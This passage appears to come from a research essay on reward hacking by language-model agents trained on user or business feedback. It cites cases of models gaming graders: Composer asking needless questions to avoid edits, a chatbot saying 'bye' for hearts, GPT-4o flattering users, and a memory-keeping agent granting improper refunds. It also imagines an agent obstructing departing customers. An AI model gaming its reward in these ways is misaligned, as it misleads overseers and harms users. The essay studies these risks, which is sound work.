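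In *CoffeeBench* (2026), other agents ran competing coffee businesses with no set target, only an instruction to maximise net income. The researchers observed no misconduct, and no agent messaged its rival. So a business goal alone doesn't necessarily lead to rule-breaking.

None of these agents was trained on its target, so the tests show how models respond to reading about a target. The tests also can't distinguish reward-seeking from obedience, because a document describing how the company will judge the agent also shows what the company wants. An intent-aligned agent would pay attention to it too.

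### What companies have rewarded so far

No developer appears to have published an account of training a language-model agent directly on results that arrived weeks later, though companies may do this privately. The published systems learn from faster signals, or use past results to build a grader that scores outputs immediately.

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, gets some of the fastest feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training it on which suggestions users accept or reject, using data from a system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Composer's feedback takes up to an hour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot to earn heart reactions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025)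 covers AdLlama, which Meta trained to write advertisements that people click on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened after the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training.

| System | Reward from real use | Delay | Gaming or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Users' responses, and the edits the model makes | Up to an hour | Broken commands; needless questions in place of risky edits |
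| Meta's chatbot | Predicted chance of a heart reaction, alongside helpfulness and safety | Reactions to single replies; the predictor scores new replies at once | Needless goodbyes |
| AdLlama | Predicted appeal of a text, learned from past click rates | Past clicks; the predictor scores new text at once | A tendency to write too much, which a length penalty countered |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals | Ratings of single replies | Flattery and excessive agreement; OpenAI withdrew the update |

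Developers can avoid the wait by rewarding a faster signal, as Meta did with AdLlama, a model that writes advertising text. Meta's real goal was purchases, but these were too rare and noisy, so it used clicks. It trained a reward model on pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly. After training, Meta tested AdLlama in a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers. Its click-through rate was 6.7% higher than that of a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The trial results played no part in AdLlama's reward.

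Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Their most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, which raised the share of messages receiving one from about 0.1% to 0.128%. In their data, a rise of ten percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of staying, so even if hearts caused people to stay, the extra hearts would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The model also said "bye" about four times as often, because past messages containing the word had been twice as likely to receive a heart. They note that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, and leave training on retention to future work.

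An account agent's developers would face the same temptation. They could train a second model to predict renewal from the first week of messages and use its predictions as the reward. This would remove the 90-day wait and most of the noise, but also much of the protection that slow results provide. The developers could update the agent thousands of times against a fixed predictor, and training would favour anything that raised the prediction, whether or not customers stayed.

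Replaying old records is somewhat safer. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that had ended in a purchase. The agent was rewarded for ranking the purchased product highly, and customers' follow-up comments were then used to correct individual replies. The paper describes purchases as sparse, delayed and difficult to attribute to particular decisions. Because the customer has already bought the product, the agent can't earn reward in training by manipulating anyone. But this works only if the record contains the right answer, and an account file doesn't show what would have kept a customer who left.

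Other developers supplement real-world feedback with quicker judgements. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that get one user evaluation per task. Because a single attempt may miss better behaviour, the model makes extra attempts in isolated copies of the task and scores them itself, using the user's evaluation as a reference point. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing advertisements, combines predicted conversion rates with measures of quality and diversity, and assigns credit using a method designed for sparse, delayed feedback.

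Nubank, a bank founded in Brazil, has people revise the prompts for its AI customer-service agents and uses other models to judge the results, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026). *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewards a customer-service agent for answers that its sources support and that cover points made by human staff. It uses the business result, how much work the agent takes off the staff, only to compare finished versions of the agent.

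Intercom's Fin Apex is the closest case to the account agent. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained the model with reinforcement learning based on whether real customer problems were resolved, but it doesn't say how long the reward was delayed or mention reward gaming. Fin advertises 8.6% more "confirmed resolutions" for the model's second version, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better help.

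All the gaming in these published cases could come from learned habits. None of the developers tested whether their model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, so the cases are evidence of reward hacking but not of reward-seeking.

### Optimisation without training

A model can also start to chase a metric while its weights stay fixed. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this *in-context reward hacking*. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts and revised them over repeated rounds of feedback. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxic posts. In another, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used error messages to get past obstacles, and they took more unsafe actions as they tried to work around more errors. These are old models, but the same loop of acting, reading the result and trying again is now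 standard in agents.

An agent that keeps notes can carry the effect from one customer to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a service agent that stored its past conversations and ratings over 100 rounds. Its conduct was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety score collapsed by round 60.

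Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented histories in which a harmful shortcut had always earned good feedback. Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases with the histories, but never without them. Telling the models to treat the histories only as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut look good, these rates don't measure how often an agent would mislead itself in ordinary work.

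Learned reward-seeking comes from training, which changes the policy, so the model acts differently on the same text. Feedback and notes change only the text. If the company deletes the account agent's notes, a habit that depends on them disappears, but a habit in the weights remains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that people can read a stored prompt or memory and restore an earlier version, although a small change in the text may have unexpected effects. In one example it cites, a revised prompt raised a model judge's approval of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at its actual task of finding defects.

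An agent can reward hack in context without desiring reward. It may be trying to follow its instructions and treating a high rating as a sign of success. But in-context reward hacking can also combine with habits learned in training. A model that has learned to look for what its grader rewards would probably search its notes for that information and need fewer examples to act on it.

Notes may change the account agent's behavior sooner than training does, because the company updates the weights four times a year, but the agent can add a note after every account. The agent would also draw many false conclusions. For example, if it tries 50 useless practices on three accounts each, and 20% of customers renew whatever it does, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one practice will be followed by renewals on all three accounts.

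### How far the coding results carry over

The answer depends largely on how the company uses its 90-day results. If it trains the agent on them directly, a few updates a year will barely change how the agent reasons about graders. That reasoning will come mostly from earlier training, which for a current model includes a lot of automatically graded coding. In that case, the results on o3 and gpt-oss are relevant because they describe the kind of model the company might start with.

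Results from short coding questions are a less reliable guide to what that model will do in customer service. The growth in o3's grader gap was much less certain on longer programming exercises than on short questions, and Claude Fable 5's internal representations of a grader were less active in ordinary use. Renewals differ from short coding questions even more than longer exercises or ordinary use do. An agent might keep attending to graders in customer service, or it might find nothing there that resembles one.

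If the company trains against a predictor of renewal or against simulated customers, the coding results carry over better. The agent again gets a quick automatic score from a flawed grader, and it has time to learn to exploit the flaws during training. The exploits would differ, since there is no test file to edit. In the published cases, the models found easy ways to look good to users or to avoid a bad score. The account agent might similarly send cheerful messages in the first week and hand over difficult customers early.

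Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is also harder to get away with in real use, because real users complain about bad work, whereas a simulated task provides only a score. Composer's developers did catch the model asking questions to avoid risky edits, because they noticed that its rate of editing had fallen, and they changed the reward. But the argument assumes that users can recognize bad work. GPT-4o's flattery got through OpenAI's trials partly because the people who tried the model liked it. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

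A longer wait would help discourage flattery, because a customer has 90 days to find out that the pleasant agent never fixed anything. Cursor's developers also expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since the user judges a complete result. But with a longer wait, the company would also take longer to discover problems that the outcome doesn't measure. If the account agent learned to obstruct customers who wanted to leave, renewals would go up, and the company might hear about the problem only when the contracts next came up for renewal.

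*Apollo Update May 2026* predicts that reinforcement learning on long tasks may push models towards subtle deception, manipulation and rule-breaking. Apollo Research says it is still studying whether misalignment grows with such training, and that work may provide direct evidence.
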